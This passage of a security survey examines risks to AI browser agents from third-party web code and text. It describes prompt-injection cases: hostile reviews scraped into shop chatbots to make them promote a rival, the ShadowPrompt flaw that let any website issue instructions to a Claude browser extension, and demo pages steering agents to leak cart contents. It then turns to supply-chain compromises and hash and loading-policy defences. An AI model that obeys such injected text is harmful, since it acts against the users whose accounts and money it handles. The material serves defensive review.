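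The model missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted region on Booking.com, none on Reddit and just over 10% on GitLab. The published figures are lower, at 5.8% for Booking.com and 8.5% for GitLab, because their totals include regions that the model wrongly marked as untrusted. These wrong markings were more common than misses on all three sites. They deprive the agent of some useful text, while a miss lets a stranger's text pass as the site's own. Even a 7% miss rate is a poor basis for a guarantee, because an attacker can target the regions that the model misses.

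### How shop chatbots mix up their sources

Chatbots on shops' websites are an example of software that collects text without recording who wrote it. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made packages that site owners install to connect their sites to a commercial language model. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 archive of the web and on 17,474 sites in the April 2025 archive.

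A chatbot needs the shop's information to answer questions about products. Most of the plugins gather it with a scraper, a program that visits the site's pages, discards the HTML and keeps the visible text. When a customer asks about a product, the software finds the passages that mention it and adds them to the model's input. On test pages, the scrapers of 15 of the 17 plugins took in visitors' reviews and comments along with the shop's descriptions, and discarding the HTML removed the markup that showed where the reviews began.

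Kaya and colleagues then checked whether this was already happening on real sites, without posting anything. They randomly chose 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 showed reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained, and 13 replied with details from the reviews. That is 13% of the sample and more than a third of the shops with reviews. The true number may be higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

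The plugins also made a mistake when they passed the text to the model. Each message to a commercial model has a role. The system role is for the developer's instructions, and model companies train their models to give it the most weight. The tool role is for material that software has fetched, and it gets the least. Seven plugins passed scraped text in the system role, so a stranger's review had the same priority as the shop owner's instructions. Only one of the 15 used the tool role.

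Kaya and colleagues simulated a shop and planted a comment meant to make its chatbot advertise a rival brand. They tested 11 commercial models and found that the role assigned to the retrieved text made a large difference. The comment succeeded in 32 to 41% of runs, depending on the shop's other instructions, when the software added the text to the system prompt, and in 6 to 13% when it used the tool role. The text had no markers around it in these runs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison shows that a harness can make a model less safe by mislabeling its sources.

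Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. On seven of the eight, a visitor could pose as the developer by adding false messages in the system role. The maker of the most popular plugin fixed this within about two months. The researchers also told that company and one other about the risk from scraped reviews, but neither had acted by publication.

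In 2024 most of these chatbots could only produce text, which limited the harm. By April 2025, 144 chatbots from the most popular plugin could use tools, for example to search the web, send notifications to staff or look up orders. Site owners would have trouble noticing a hostile review, because most plugins didn't show them the retrieved text. Kaya and colleagues built a program that uses a model to find the parts of a page that visitors write, so that the scraper can skip them. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found every such part, with one false alarm, and cost about five cents per page.

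### ShadowPrompt and trust by domain name

In the ShadowPrompt case, a harness treated input from a supplier as if it came from the user. The harness was Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which had more than three million users. The supplier was Arkose Labs, which provides CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from bots. Its code ran on a-cdn.claude.ai, a subdomain of Anthropic's site. The security company Koi found the problem and published it in March 2026.

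The extension accepted instructions from any subdomain of claude.ai and treated them as if the user had typed them. An old version of Arkose Labs' CAPTCHA component, which was still online, had a cross-site scripting flaw. Together, these two faults allowed any website that a user visited to give instructions to the user's assistant, without a click or a request for permission. According to Koi, an attacker could have used this to read the user's files and chat history, take over access to a Gmail account and send email in the user's name.

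Koi reported the faults to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. The Hacker News gives the date as 27 December, which in Koi's timeline is the day Anthropic confirmed the report. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic changed the extension to accept instructions only from claude.ai itself, and the repaired version is 1.0.41. People with older versions were still exposed, so Koi reported the CAPTCHA flaw to Arkose Labs on 3 February, and Arkose Labs fixed it on 19 February.

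The browser treats claude.ai and a-cdn.claude.ai as different origins, so it would have kept Anthropic and Arkose Labs apart. The extension was looser and treated everything under claude.ai as Anthropic. Iqbal's tracing and most of the surveys of third parties group addresses the same way, and would have counted Arkose Labs' code as Anthropic's own. That miscount does no harm by itself in a survey, but in a harness the same grouping determines whose instructions the agent follows.

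As the repair shows, a reviewer should check that every channel through which a harness accepts instructions has a list of permitted senders that names exact origins, and should find out whose code runs on each origin. An exact list would still fail if a supplier's script ran in the main document of claude.ai, because the script would have claude.ai's origin.

### Whether a hostile script needs an agent

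A script in a page's main document already controls that page, so a hostile supplier of such a script arguably doesn't need an agent, and listing the supplier among an agent's risks counts an existing risk twice. Several researchers who design defenses for agents reason this way. Iqbal excludes any attacker who could reach the same goal without the agent. Villa and colleagues treat hostile scripts on a trusted site as ordinary cross-site scripting, which the site is responsible for preventing, and Nikolić and colleagues do much the same.

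The objection is largely right about the page itself. A supplier's script that can copy a card number from a checkout form can do so whether a person or an agent typed it, so no control on the agent could fully protect that page.

The objection fails once the agent can reach something outside the page. The same-origin policy keeps a script on a shop's page from reading the user's mailbox. An agent with access to both has no such barrier, so the script can write an instruction on the shop's page that the agent may carry out in the mailbox. ShadowPrompt followed this pattern, since the attacker's website could reach people's mail and files only through the assistant. That attack was unusually easy because the assistant received the instructions as if they came from the user, whereas text on a page first has to get the model to follow it.

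A script may also be able to use an agent to get around the browser's checks for a human user, because some of those checks require a click and the agent can supply it.

Other writers have less access to the page to begin with, so they gain more by influencing the agent. Iqbal built two example pages to show this. The first is a shop's checkout page containing a payment company's form in a frame from another origin. The frame cannot see what is in the shopping cart, but an agent that reads the whole page can be induced to type the names of the items into the form. The second is a comparison site for insurance quotes, where one insurer's non-malicious script passes on promotional text from brokers. A broker who runs no code gets the agent to open that insurer's quote when the user had asked for a different one. Iqbal told the model to follow any instructions it found, so these examples show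 what a persuaded agent could do but don't measure how easily an agent is persuaded.

| Writer | What it can do without an agent | What it gains with one |
|---|---|---|
| User, seller or advertiser who supplies only text | Mislead people who read it | Clicks and typing with the user's authority, on this page and wherever else the agent has access |
| Frame from another origin | Run code and collect what the user enters inside the frame | Information from the rest of the page, actions on it, and the agent's access elsewhere |
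| Operator, or supplier with a script in the main document | Read and change the whole page and act in the user's session there | The agent's access to other sites and tools |
| Supplier on a subdomain of a trusted site | Run code in its own origin | The standing of the site, or even of the user, if the harness trusts the whole domain |

The last column depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can use the user's mailbox, a hostile commenter and a hostile script both gain access to it, and they differ only in what each can do on the page.

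Text-only writers therefore deserve more attention in a review of an agent than in a review of the same website. They gain the most, there are many of them, and they need only an account or the price of an advertisement. A script supplier usually has a business to protect and no wish to harm its customers' visitors, so the risk it adds depends mainly on how often such companies lose control of their code.

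## Judging how often a supplier of web code is compromised

No public register lists each time a supplier of web code lost control of it. The evidence comes from suppliers' notices, security companies' reports, news stories and a few regulators' decisions. These sources are a much better guide to how suppliers lose control of their code than to how often it happens.

### How suppliers lose control of their code

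In February 2018, an attacker altered Browsealoud, a script from the British company Texthelp that reads web pages aloud for people who have trouble reading them. The altered script made visitors' computers mine cryptocurrency for the attacker while the page was open. It ran on more than 4,000 sites, including government sites, according to *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025). One belonged to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Scott Helme, a security researcher, traced the code to Texthelp after a friend's antivirus program gave a warning on the ICO's site.

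An attacker can change a supplier's scripts by breaking into a system that neither runs the product nor holds its source code. In June 2026, this happened to three products from Awesome Motive, which sells marketing tools for WordPress sites. According to OptinMonster's *Security Incident* (2026), the attacker used a known flaw in another company's plugin to enter the server behind Awesome Motive's marketing website. There the attacker found a key to the company's account with a content delivery network, and used it to change the files that the network sends to customers' sites. The company says the servers that run the products and hold their source code were separate and were not breached, so a customer who audited the source code would have found nothing wrong.

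The altered script waited until a site's administrator logged in, then tried to create a hidden administrator account and install a concealed plugin that gave the attacker control of the site. Sansec's *OptinMonster supply chain attack hits 1.2 million sites* (2026) lists separate domains for the three products, OptinMonster, TrustPulse and PushEngage. An inventory by domain would therefore show several suppliers, even though one stolen key was enough to compromise all of them.

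In November 2026, a flaw in a supplier's own product led to an attack on its customers' sites. Optimizely sells a service that lets a site show different versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. Each customer's script has a field for the customer's own code, and on 16 November an attacker added code to that field for many customers at once. Helme (2026), in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely*, found the added code in scripts belonging to 178 organizations, including the BBC, CNN, Zoom and HSBC. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's, copied card details, and stole cookies and screenshots. It also directed iPhones and iPads to software that takes over outdated devices. The next day, Optimizely confirmed that an attacker had exploited a flaw and that it had fixed the flaw and removed the code. It did not explain the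 flaw or say how many customers were affected.

Visitors didn't have to click anything for the hostile code to run. Krebs (2026), in *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites*, quotes Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox, who says sites load Optimizely's script near the top of the page without waiting for the visitor to consent to cookies. An agent that opened one of these pages in a browser just to read it would also have run the script. Sites that served the script from their own subdomain, where a count by domain would miss it, also passed on the hostile code. The same-origin policy protected some card payments. According to an expert cited in *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites* (Greig, 2026), the code could read card forms that a site had built itself, but not those in a payment company's frame.

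An attacker can also buy the supplier. The domain polyfill.io served a free script that added missing features to old browsers, and in February 2024 a company called Funnull bought it. That June, Sansec found that the script was sending some phone users to a betting site. SecurityWeek noted that modern browsers no longer needed the script, that Cloudflare was offering a safe replacement, and that Google was warning advertisers.

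In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, mainly for supplying internet infrastructure to investment scams that had cost American victims more than $200 million. In its announcement, the Treasury also accused Funnull of altering code to redirect visitors from legitimate sites. OffSeq's *Polyfill Supply Chain Attack Impacting 100k Sites Linked to North Korea* relays a later finding of North Korean involvement, so it may still be unsettled who directed the attack.

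Some sites still loaded the polyfill.io script almost two years after its compromise was widely publicized, although removing it only required deleting one line from their pages. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the domain became active again in late May 2026 and caused browsers on these sites to show a login prompt that appeared to come from the site itself.

Outside code can also enter a site before any browser requests it. Developers download JavaScript packages from a registry called npm and build them into their site's files. In September 2025 an attacker posing as npm's support staff tricked the maintainer of two very popular packages, chalk and debug, into giving up his login. The attacker then released altered versions of at least 18 packages, which redirected cryptocurrency payments made in the browser. These versions were available for about two hours. Only sites built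 with them during that time received the hostile code, and they kept it until someone rebuilt them. Browsers would have loaded the code as part of the site's own files, so their requests would not have shown that it came from outside.

Published accounts of compromises at other suppliers describe the effects better than the cause. Okendo supplies a widget that displays customers' reviews on shopping sites. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that ThreatLabz, the security company Zscaler's research team, found hostile code in the widget on 14 May 2026, and that Okendo confirmed the incident and restored the script. SecuriTricks' *Okendo Reviews Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that visitors saw a false prompt meant to persuade them to run commands that would install spying or remote-control software. Attackers also replaced cryptocurrency addresses using scripts from two companies that measure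 advertising, AppsFlyer and Adform. Rescana's *AppsFlyer Web SDK Supply Chain Attack* puts the number of sites involved in the AppsFlyer case in the thousands, and GajShield's *Adform Script Compromise* describes the Adform case.

### What the UK regulator decided about Ticketmaster and British Airways

Ticketmaster's site, including its payment page, had a customer service chatbot from a company called Inbenta. In early 2018 an attacker altered Inbenta's script so that it copied the card details customers typed on the payment page. Monzo, a British bank, noticed a pattern of fraud among its customers who had used Ticketmaster, and other banks and card companies also passed on warnings. According to the ICO, Ticketmaster began monitoring traffic on its payment page nine weeks after the first warning. It removed the chatbot on 23 June 2018.

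Ticketmaster blamed Inbenta's software. Inbenta replied that it would have advised against putting the script on the payment page, but that Ticketmaster had done so without telling it. In November 2020 the ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million for failing to assess the risk of a chatbot on a payment page, failing to put suitable safeguards in place, and taking too long to find the source of the fraud. Ticketmaster still had a duty to protect its customers' data, even though its supplier had failed. The fine covered only the last month of the breach because the relevant law took effect on 25 May 2018. Ticketmaster said it would appeal.

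The ICO criticized Ticketmaster for a choice it had made about Inbenta, a supplier at level 1. The decision is much less informative about an operator's responsibility for a level 2 company it has never heard of. The fine also came more than two years after the theft, so it is of limited comfort to someone whose agent typed in a card number.

The attacker in the 2018 British Airways breach changed a script on the airline's own website, so no supplier of web code was compromised, although lists of supplier failures often include the case. The attacker had entered the airline's network in June with the login of someone who worked for a cargo handler. For 15 days, the changed script also sent the attacker the card details that customers entered on the site. An outsider alerted the airline on 5 September. In October 2020, the ICO fined British Airways £20 million for failing to secure its own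 systems properly.

An inventory would have listed the altered file as first-party code, and removing every third party from the page would not have helped. The cargo handler's employee had no role in publishing the website, so a list of everyone who writes for the site would not have shown that route either.

### How far the failures spread and how long they lasted

| Case | Extent as published | Source of the figure | How long the code was live | Who noticed |
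|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsealoud, 2018 | Over 4,000 sites | So and colleagues | About 4 hours | A visitor's antivirus program |
| Ticketmaster and Inbenta, 2018 | Up to 9.4 million customers | ICO | About 4 months | Banks |
| British Airways, 2018 | About 430,000 people | ICO | 15 days | An outsider |
| polyfill.io, 2024 | Over 100,000 sites | SecurityWeek | Uncertain, at most 4 months | Sansec |
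| chalk and debug, 2025 | Over 2 billion downloads a week | npm | About 2 hours | Outside developers and researchers |
| Okendo, May 2026 | Over 18,000 brands | SecuriTricks | No published figure | Zscaler |
| OptinMonster and TrustPulse, June 2026 | 1.2 million sites, including PushEngage's | Sansec | At least 25 minutes | Sansec, and the supplier by its own account |
| PushEngage, June 2026 | Included above | Sansec | From 12 June into 14 June | The same |
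| Optimizely, November 2026 | 178 organizations | Helme | About 17 hours | Security companies, and the supplier by its own account |

The figures for extent count different things, so they can't be used to rank the cases. Optimizely's case, which looks the smallest of those in 2026, is the only one where someone counted scripts that contained the hostile code. The figures for Okendo and Awesome Motive count everyone who used the product, whether or not they received the code. The npm figures count downloads rather than sites, and many of those downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same package repeatedly.

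*Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Helme's company, Report URI, which monitors the scripts that websites run, checked 1,611 Optimizely scripts and found hostile code in 188, or about 12%. If those scripts were typical, a headline based on Optimizely's customer list would have overstated the spread roughly eightfold. The count of 178 organizations is still too low, because Report URI could check only the scripts it found in time.

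The estimates for polyfill.io differ at least threefold. SecurityWeek reported over 100,000 sites, So and colleagues cite hundreds of thousands, and the scanning company Censys counted about 385,000 hosts that still linked to the domain a week after the news broke. One site can use several hosts, which may explain part of the gap. None of these figures measures how many visitors the script redirected.

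The published durations are also uncertain. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the hostile code in OptinMonster and TrustPulse was gone by 22:42 on 12 June, 25 minutes after Sansec first saw it. But Sansec's timeline shows the code still present at 22:42 and the scripts clean at 19:02 the next day. So 25 minutes is a minimum, and the supplier's own estimate of "a few hours" is more plausible.

Customers of one supplier can also be exposed for very different lengths of time. Helme's timeline shows hostile code in the BBC's Optimizely script at 04:21 and a change to Zoom's at 11:20. The mass cleanup began at about 20:40, and just over an hour later only one of the 188 scripts still had the code. An attacker had reinfected the script of another customer, Smartsheet, after it was cleaned.

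How much these durations matter to an agent depends on how often it visits. If an agent opens a page once a day at a random time, its chance of encountering a 25-minute compromise is under 2%. The chance rises to 17% for a four-hour compromise and 71% for a 17-hour one. An agent that visits every hour would be certain to encounter the last two. These figures somewhat understate the risk from shorter incidents, because some of their effects outlast the hostile script. The hidden accounts and plugins from the Awesome Motive attack stayed on a site until its owner removed them. On 14 and 15 June, the security company Patchstack blocked 271 attempts to create such accounts on 13 sites.

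The longest thefts were at single companies, Ticketmaster and British Airways, while the Browsealoud and Optimizely compromises each affected many sites and lasted less than a day. This may be because many more people watch a script that runs on thousands of sites. There are too few cases to be sure, and polyfill.io may be an exception, since its code targeted only certain visitors.

The amount of money stolen is a poor measure of how serious these incidents were. Report URI estimated that the Optimizely attacker stole about $7,500 in cryptocurrency, according to Krebs, or at least $7,000, according to Greig. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, but Helme told Greig that he had no way to count the stolen cards, cookies and screenshots, or the infected phones.

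### One supplier on most sites

Ikram and colleagues scanned all the suppliers they had found, rather than reporting individual cases. They submitted 68,828 third-party domains to VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from more than 68 antivirus tools and lists. They called a domain suspicious if at least ten of the tools flagged it, and 1.2% met that test. Yet 73% of the sites loaded something from at least one suspicious domain, and about a quarter loaded from three or more.

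Google Analytics, the most widely used visitor-counting service, accounted for much of the gap between those two percentages. It had a score of 51 during the study, which the researchers first took for an error. They then found that the service had been loading something from another domain, known for distributing adware and spyware, but they could not tell why. The service had stopped doing this by October 2018. When the researchers reclassified Google Analytics as harmless, the number of exposed sites fell by 63%, to about 27% of all sites.

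The share of suppliers with a problem is a poor guide to the share of sites with one. The top fifth of third-party domains received 86% of all requests, so the share of affected sites depends mostly on whether the problem is at one of those domains. If an agent's hundred approved sites all load the same analytics script, their risks are linked, because a compromise of that script could affect every site.

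Most of the exposure came from level 1, the suppliers that operators had chosen themselves. About 61% of sites loaded something suspicious at level 1, compared with 5% at level 2 and 1% at level 3. Google Analytics probably explains much of the level 1 figure. The level 2 figure was higher for news sites, at 13%. Operators can remove a bad supplier at level 1, but to remove one at level 2 they may have to give up the useful company that brought it in.

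"Suspicious" is a weak label, because VirusTotal's warnings cover anything from sending private data over an unencrypted connection to distributing malware. Ikram and colleagues suggest that the Russian social network VK had a high score because malicious phone apps tried to log users in through it, which is little evidence that VK's own scripts were hostile. They also ran 7,166 suspicious scripts in a test system and found that 99.5% of them produced files. VirusTotal classed only about 1% of the files it could examine as trojans or exploit kits, and almost 99% as adware or click bots, which generate false clicks on advertisements. Adware and click bots are unwelcome, but they are a different problem from the theft of card numbers.

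The label can also miss the most important cases. Optimizely's domain belonged to a legitimate business, and the scripts on it became malicious within hours. A score based on past reports would probably have given no warning that morning. A reviewer who checks an agent's suppliers against such a service learns something about their reputation, but not whether an attacker controls one of them today.

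### What the record leaves unknown

Suppose that a page has *n* suppliers, each with the same probability *p* of serving hostile code in a given year. If the suppliers are compromised independently, the probability that at least one of them serves hostile code that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With nine suppliers, the median number of outside domains in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the result is 0.9% if *p* is one in a thousand and 8.6% if it is one in a hundred. A reviewer would need to know *p* to make a reliable estimate, but nobody has measured it.

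Dividing the known cases by the number of suppliers doesn't give a reliable rate. Helme found that in the days before the Optimizely incident, the same attacker had placed hostile code through Kissmetrics, StorifyMe and Minute Media. With Okendo, Awesome Motive and Adform, that makes seven companies in 2026. Seven out of the 68,828 domains that Ikram and colleagues found would be about one in 10,000, but most of those domains supply little to anyone, and attackers have good reason to prefer the popular ones. The seven also include only incidents that someone noticed and published. Helme, who has followed such attacks for more than a decade, writes in *Reflecting on the Optimizely Incident and Why We Keep Failing* (2026) that the industry has seen them "hundreds of times", though this is an impression rather than a count.

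Assuming that suppliers are compromised independently of one another is also a mistake. One attacker compromised at least four suppliers in November 2026, and Helme traces the same attacker's code to a script on Turkish sites in September. Several suppliers on a page can therefore be compromised in the same week for the same reason.

Counts of compromises leave out undetected cases, and some attackers work hard to avoid detection. The malicious code in OptinMonster ran only for logged-in administrators and stopped if it detected an automated browser. The polyfill.io script acted only on certain phones at certain times of day. Okendo's altered widget checked which browser the visitor was using and kept a record of earlier visits. A researcher's crawler would have missed the malicious behavior in many of these situations, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a script is safe for everyone.

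Such filters can make an agent more or less likely than a person to receive hostile code. An agent in an automated browser may have been safe from the OptinMonster code, but one in an administrator's own logged-in browser may not have been. Traffic figures don't help much in estimating this likelihood. VPNCentral's *SmartApeSG Hackers Abused Okendo Reviews Widget to Target E-Commerce Visitors* reports that Zscaler blocked nearly 15,000 attempts in one day and one affected shop has about 7 million visitors a month. Zscaler warned that traffic is not the same as infections.

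No published account of these cases describes hostile text written for an AI agent. The attackers wanted card numbers, cryptocurrency, control of websites, computing power or visitors for a betting site. The Okendo case came closest because the harm depended on the visitor following written instructions, but these were meant for people.

Even without prompt injection, an agent that took a payment address from an altered page would have sent the money to the attacker. The attackers' access would also have let them add content aimed at agents. Helme points out that whoever altered Optimizely's scripts could have put a false report of a nuclear strike on the BBC's site, and that only their own choice stopped them.

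## Checking what hashes and loading policies protect

A site's operator has two standard ways to restrict what suppliers can put on a page. With subresource integrity (SRI), the browser checks a file against a hash that the operator has published. A Content Security Policy (CSP) lists the sources from which the browser may load scripts and other content. The browser enforces these rules but the operator must set them, so an agent benefits only on sites whose operators have done so.

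### How a hash protects a file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one character produces a completely different one. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2026), the current draft from the web's main standards body, gives the example of a one-line script that displays "Hello, world." The hash function SHA-384 turns that script into a 64-character string that begins with H8BRh8j4.

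Suppose a shop loads this script from a content delivery network.

1. The shop's developer inspects the script and computes its hash.
2. The developer puts the hash in the script tag on the shop's page, shortened here:

```
<script src="https://cdn.example/hello.js"
        integrity="sha384-H8BRh8j4..."
        crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

3. When a visitor opens the page, the browser downloads the file from the delivery network and computes the hash itself.
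4. If the two hashes match, the browser runs the script. If they differ, it refuses to run the script and signals an error, so that the page can load a copy from somewhere else.

An attacker who alters the file on the delivery network can't run it on the shop's page without also changing the hash, which is on the shop's own server. The tag needs its last line because the same-origin policy normally keeps a page from reading another origin's files. SRI therefore works only if the supplier's server permits the shop's page to read the file.

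A tag can list several hashes, so an operator can allow both the old and new versions of a file during an update. If the hash is blank, or comes from a hash function the browser doesn't support, the browser runs the file without checking it.

The hash also has to come from someone other than the script's supplier. *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2023) reports two sites that broke this rule. Both used Browsealoud, the reading aid that an attacker had altered in 2018. A small script from Browsealoud's server fetched the current hash from the same server, then added the main script to the page with that hash attached. Anyone who controlled the server could have changed both the script and the hash.

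### How a policy limits where scripts come from

A CSP is usually a header, a line of instructions that the server sends along with the page. Its script-src directive lists the permitted sources of scripts. A shop might send this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://widgets.example
```

The browser then runs script files from the shop's own origin and from widgets.example, and blocks all others. Other directives restrict images, frames and connections in the same way.

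CSP was originally designed to stop cross-site scripting, such as code hidden in a comment. A policy on scripts therefore also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly in the page. Many operators have inline scripts of their own, and the keyword "unsafe-inline" lets all inline scripts run, including an attacker's. A nonce is safer because someone who writes a comment can't guess it. It is a random value that the server creates for each visit and puts in both the header and the tags of the scripts it trusts.

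A list of sources stops an inclusion chain at the first party the operator didn't list. If the BBC's policy named the widget company at level 1 but not the advertiser at level 2, the browser would block the advertiser's script. To keep the advertising, the BBC would have to find and list every company on the chain, then update the list whenever a supplier changed its own suppliers. *Security* (2024), a chapter of HTTP Archive's Web Almanac, reports one policy that listed 1,020 different hosts.

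The keyword "strict-dynamic" spares operators this work. If the BBC gave the widget company's script a nonce, the browser would let that script load others from any origin, and those could load more in turn. The keyword makes transitive trust an explicit rule, because the browser accepts the advertiser's script if the widget company's script loads it. It is still a reasonable defense against hostile comments, since an attacker's injected tag has no nonce, but it offers almost no protection against a supplier's supplier.

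Even a strict list checks only a file's address. If an attacker replaces the file at widgets.example, the browser runs the replacement. Many parties can also share one domain. Google's tag manager serves every customer's scripts from the same domain and uses an ID in the address to select which customer's scripts to load. Attackers have exploited this by substituting a different ID, as So and colleagues note in their 2025 paper. The tag manager's domain is the outside host that policies name most often, and a policy that allows it allows every customer's scripts.

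### How many pages use the two checks

SRI was rare for several years after it became a standard in 2016. So and colleagues report that studies from 2017 and 2018 found it on fewer than 1% of sites, and that Chapuis and colleagues (2020) found it on 3.4% of pages. HTTP Archive's *Security* (2025), the newest edition of the Web Almanac's chapter, reports it on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages, up about 2.5 percentage points in a year. The surveys covered different sets of pages, so they don't show how much of the rise since 2020 is real growth.

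A page counts as using SRI if at least one tag has a hash. On the median page that uses it, hashes cover only 2.82% of scripts, or about one in 35, and at the 90th percentile they cover only one in eight. The median must exclude pages without SRI, which make up about three quarters of the total and would bring it down to zero. Median coverage was 3.23% in 2024 and had hardly changed since 2022.

Scripts are often protected because a supplier chose to include the hash. Google's domain gstatic.com accounts for about 35% of the scripts with a hash, and most of the other leading sources are public delivery networks. These networks have long offered ready-made tags that include the hash, and Chapuis and colleagues concluded that much of the growth came from developers copying and pasting. In 2022, the shop platform Shopify supplied more than a fifth of all protected scripts. By 2024 it was no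 longer among the leading sources because it had moved to a similar check that the survey doesn't count as SRI. The adoption figure can therefore change substantially without many site operators making a decision.

Coverage by supplier is a better measure than coverage by script, because an attacker who controls a supplier's server needs only one unprotected file. On a randomly chosen day, 8,911 of the sites that So and colleagues studied in 2021 and 2022 used SRI. On average, these sites had about one supplier whose scripts all had hashes and 15 suppliers whose scripts had none. About a fifth didn't fully cover any supplier.

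CSP has spread more steadily, from 12% of sites in 2021 to 21.9% in 2025. Most operators use it for purposes other than restricting scripts, such as forcing encrypted connections or preventing other sites from framing their pages. In the 2024 edition, only 15 to 17% of policies had a script-src directive, or about 3% of sites. A general directive that also restricts scripts was equally common, so probably between 3% and 6% of sites limited scripts at all.

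Most of those limits are loose. According to HTTP Archive, 92% of script policies in 2025 contained "unsafe-inline", about 20% used nonces and about 10% used "strict-dynamic". Browsers ignore "unsafe-inline" when a policy also has a nonce, so the 92% somewhat overstates the problem, but at least 72% of script policies must have had the keyword without a nonce. This mainly helps attackers who can insert code into the page through comments and forms. Even when a policy allows inline scripts, a list of permitted hosts still blocks scripts loaded from unlisted suppliers.

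Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026*, reports a more recent crawl of the million most popular sites. Of the 819,002 that responded, 170,057 (about 21%) had a CSP, more than twice the number in 2022. "Unsafe-inline" appeared in 46.8% of those policies. That doesn't contradict the 92%, because Helme's figure is a share of all policies, including those that don't mention scripts.

Home-page surveys probably understate how often sites protect the pages where agents log in or pay. Helme notes that many customers of his monitoring company, Report URI, use its service only on account pages and payment forms, which his crawler doesn't visit. A reviewer therefore has to check the headers and script tags on the pages the agent uses.

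### Why most scripts have no hash

A hash is useful only for a file that stays the same, and suppliers change many scripts constantly. The usual evidence is two figures in a 2025 paper by So and colleagues: only 11% of script URLs are static, and only 3% of scripts have static content. Both figures come from the same team's 2023 study and need some explanation.

For that study, a crawler visited up to ten pages on each of 44,503 sites every day for 77 days, ending in February 2022. It recorded 5.9 million scripts from outside domains. The researchers counted each combination of site and script address as one script, ignoring anything after a question mark in the address. About 11% of these scripts kept the same address throughout, while 51% had an address that lasted only a day.

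This method counts a script again each time its address changes. Suppose a page has two scripts, one at a fixed address and one whose address changes daily. After 77 days the crawler has recorded 78 scripts. Just over 1% of them are static, even though half of the page's scripts were static on any given day. The researchers acknowledge that changing addresses inflated their total and that a small fraction of sites contributed an abnormally large number. The 11% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of scripts on a typical page that have stable addresses.

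The 3% figure is the share of scripts that kept both their address and their content. In the original study, 79% of scripts never changed their content while the crawler could observe them, though many of their addresses soon disappeared.

The crawler found 223,515 scripts at the same address every day. Of these, 27% never changed and 16% changed daily. Even an operator who needed each hash to last only eight days would have had trouble with 62% of them. The browser blocks a hashed script after any unexpected change, so adding a hash risks breaking the page whenever the supplier improves its code.

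Updating the hash faster often wouldn't help, because different visitors receive different versions of the same script and no single hash can match them all. In a study by So and colleagues, a simple program requested each script that changed daily twice more on the same day. Only 18% of these scripts gave consistent responses throughout. The rest varied with the program making the request, the time, or something the researchers couldn't identify.

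Many changes are trivial. In a sample of scripts that changed daily but were the same for everyone, about 59% changed only data values on an average day, while about 32% changed their code. A script loader from the marketing company HubSpot moved one of its functions around with no apparent pattern. The researchers still concluded that a browser can't tell harmless changes from malicious ones without outside information, because changing a data value can alter what a script does, for example when the value is the address of another script.

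Suppliers also mix stable and changing files. About 44% of script suppliers in the study served only scripts that never changed, and an operator could in principle protect a page against all of them. But these suppliers provided only 6.5% of the unchanging scripts. Almost all the rest came from suppliers that also served changing scripts, so an operator who hashed the stable ones would still be exposed to the same suppliers. The study estimates that at least 31% of sites, and possibly as many as 98%, would struggle to protect themselves with hashes alone. The lower figure is the share of sites with a script that changed every day, and the higher is the share with a script that changed at all.

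Mistakes in these hashes are hard to notice. The 2023 study found sites that listed different hashes for the same script on different pages. Some hashes were blank, so the browser checked nothing, and others were wrong, so the browser blocked a legitimate script. A few of these errors lasted for months. When a check fails, the browser records it in the developer console, which most visitors never open, and the SRI attribute alone doesn't report the failure to the site's operator.

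### Rules that allow a script to change

In a 2025 paper, So and colleagues propose LiMS, a link integrity management system that checks other properties of a file when its exact bytes can't be fixed. An operator might require that a script's domain be more than a year old, or that the script contact only the domains it contacted before. Other rules cover whether a domain is on a list of known threats or which country a server is in.

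LiMS runs as a service worker, a script that a site installs in the visitor's browser and that can intercept the site's network requests. Before the browser fetches a supplier's file, the service worker queries the site's own server to check whether the file has passed the operator's rules. A separate program on the server checks the files and stores the results, so the visitor seldom has to wait for a check. If a file fails a rule, the system blocks it for all visitors and alerts the operator.

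The researchers simulated the system on 450 sites and obtained complete timings for 394. It added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the median first visit, depending on the connection, and almost nothing to later visits. On simulated Wi-Fi, the median first visit rose from 2.13 to 2.53 seconds. These timings don't account for running the rules or for the distance between visitors and the checking server.

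They also looked at a year of archived home pages from 85 sites to see how much upkeep the rules would need. On 45 of the sites, no newly linked domain was younger than the youngest already linked, so a rule about domain age would rarely have needed changing. A blog that links to many other sites was an exception.

The paper argues that such rules would have stopped several known attacks, but it doesn't test whether the rules detect new ones. The main difficulty is that the server downloads its own copy of each file. An attacker can pass the check by sending the server a clean copy and some visitors a hostile one, and several of the scripts compromised since 2024 were selective in this way. The service worker can't make up for this, because the browser doesn't let it read the contents of files from other origins.

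### Requiring hashes and accepting signatures

Two newer browser features address different weaknesses of SRI. The first, the Integrity-Policy header, makes the browser block any script file whose tag has no hash. Before this header, according to Chromium's *Intent to Implement and Ship*, operators could not be sure that the browser was checking all of their scripts. Helme's *Integrity Policy* recommends starting with a version of the header that only reports unprotected scripts, so that operators can see which scripts still need a hash.

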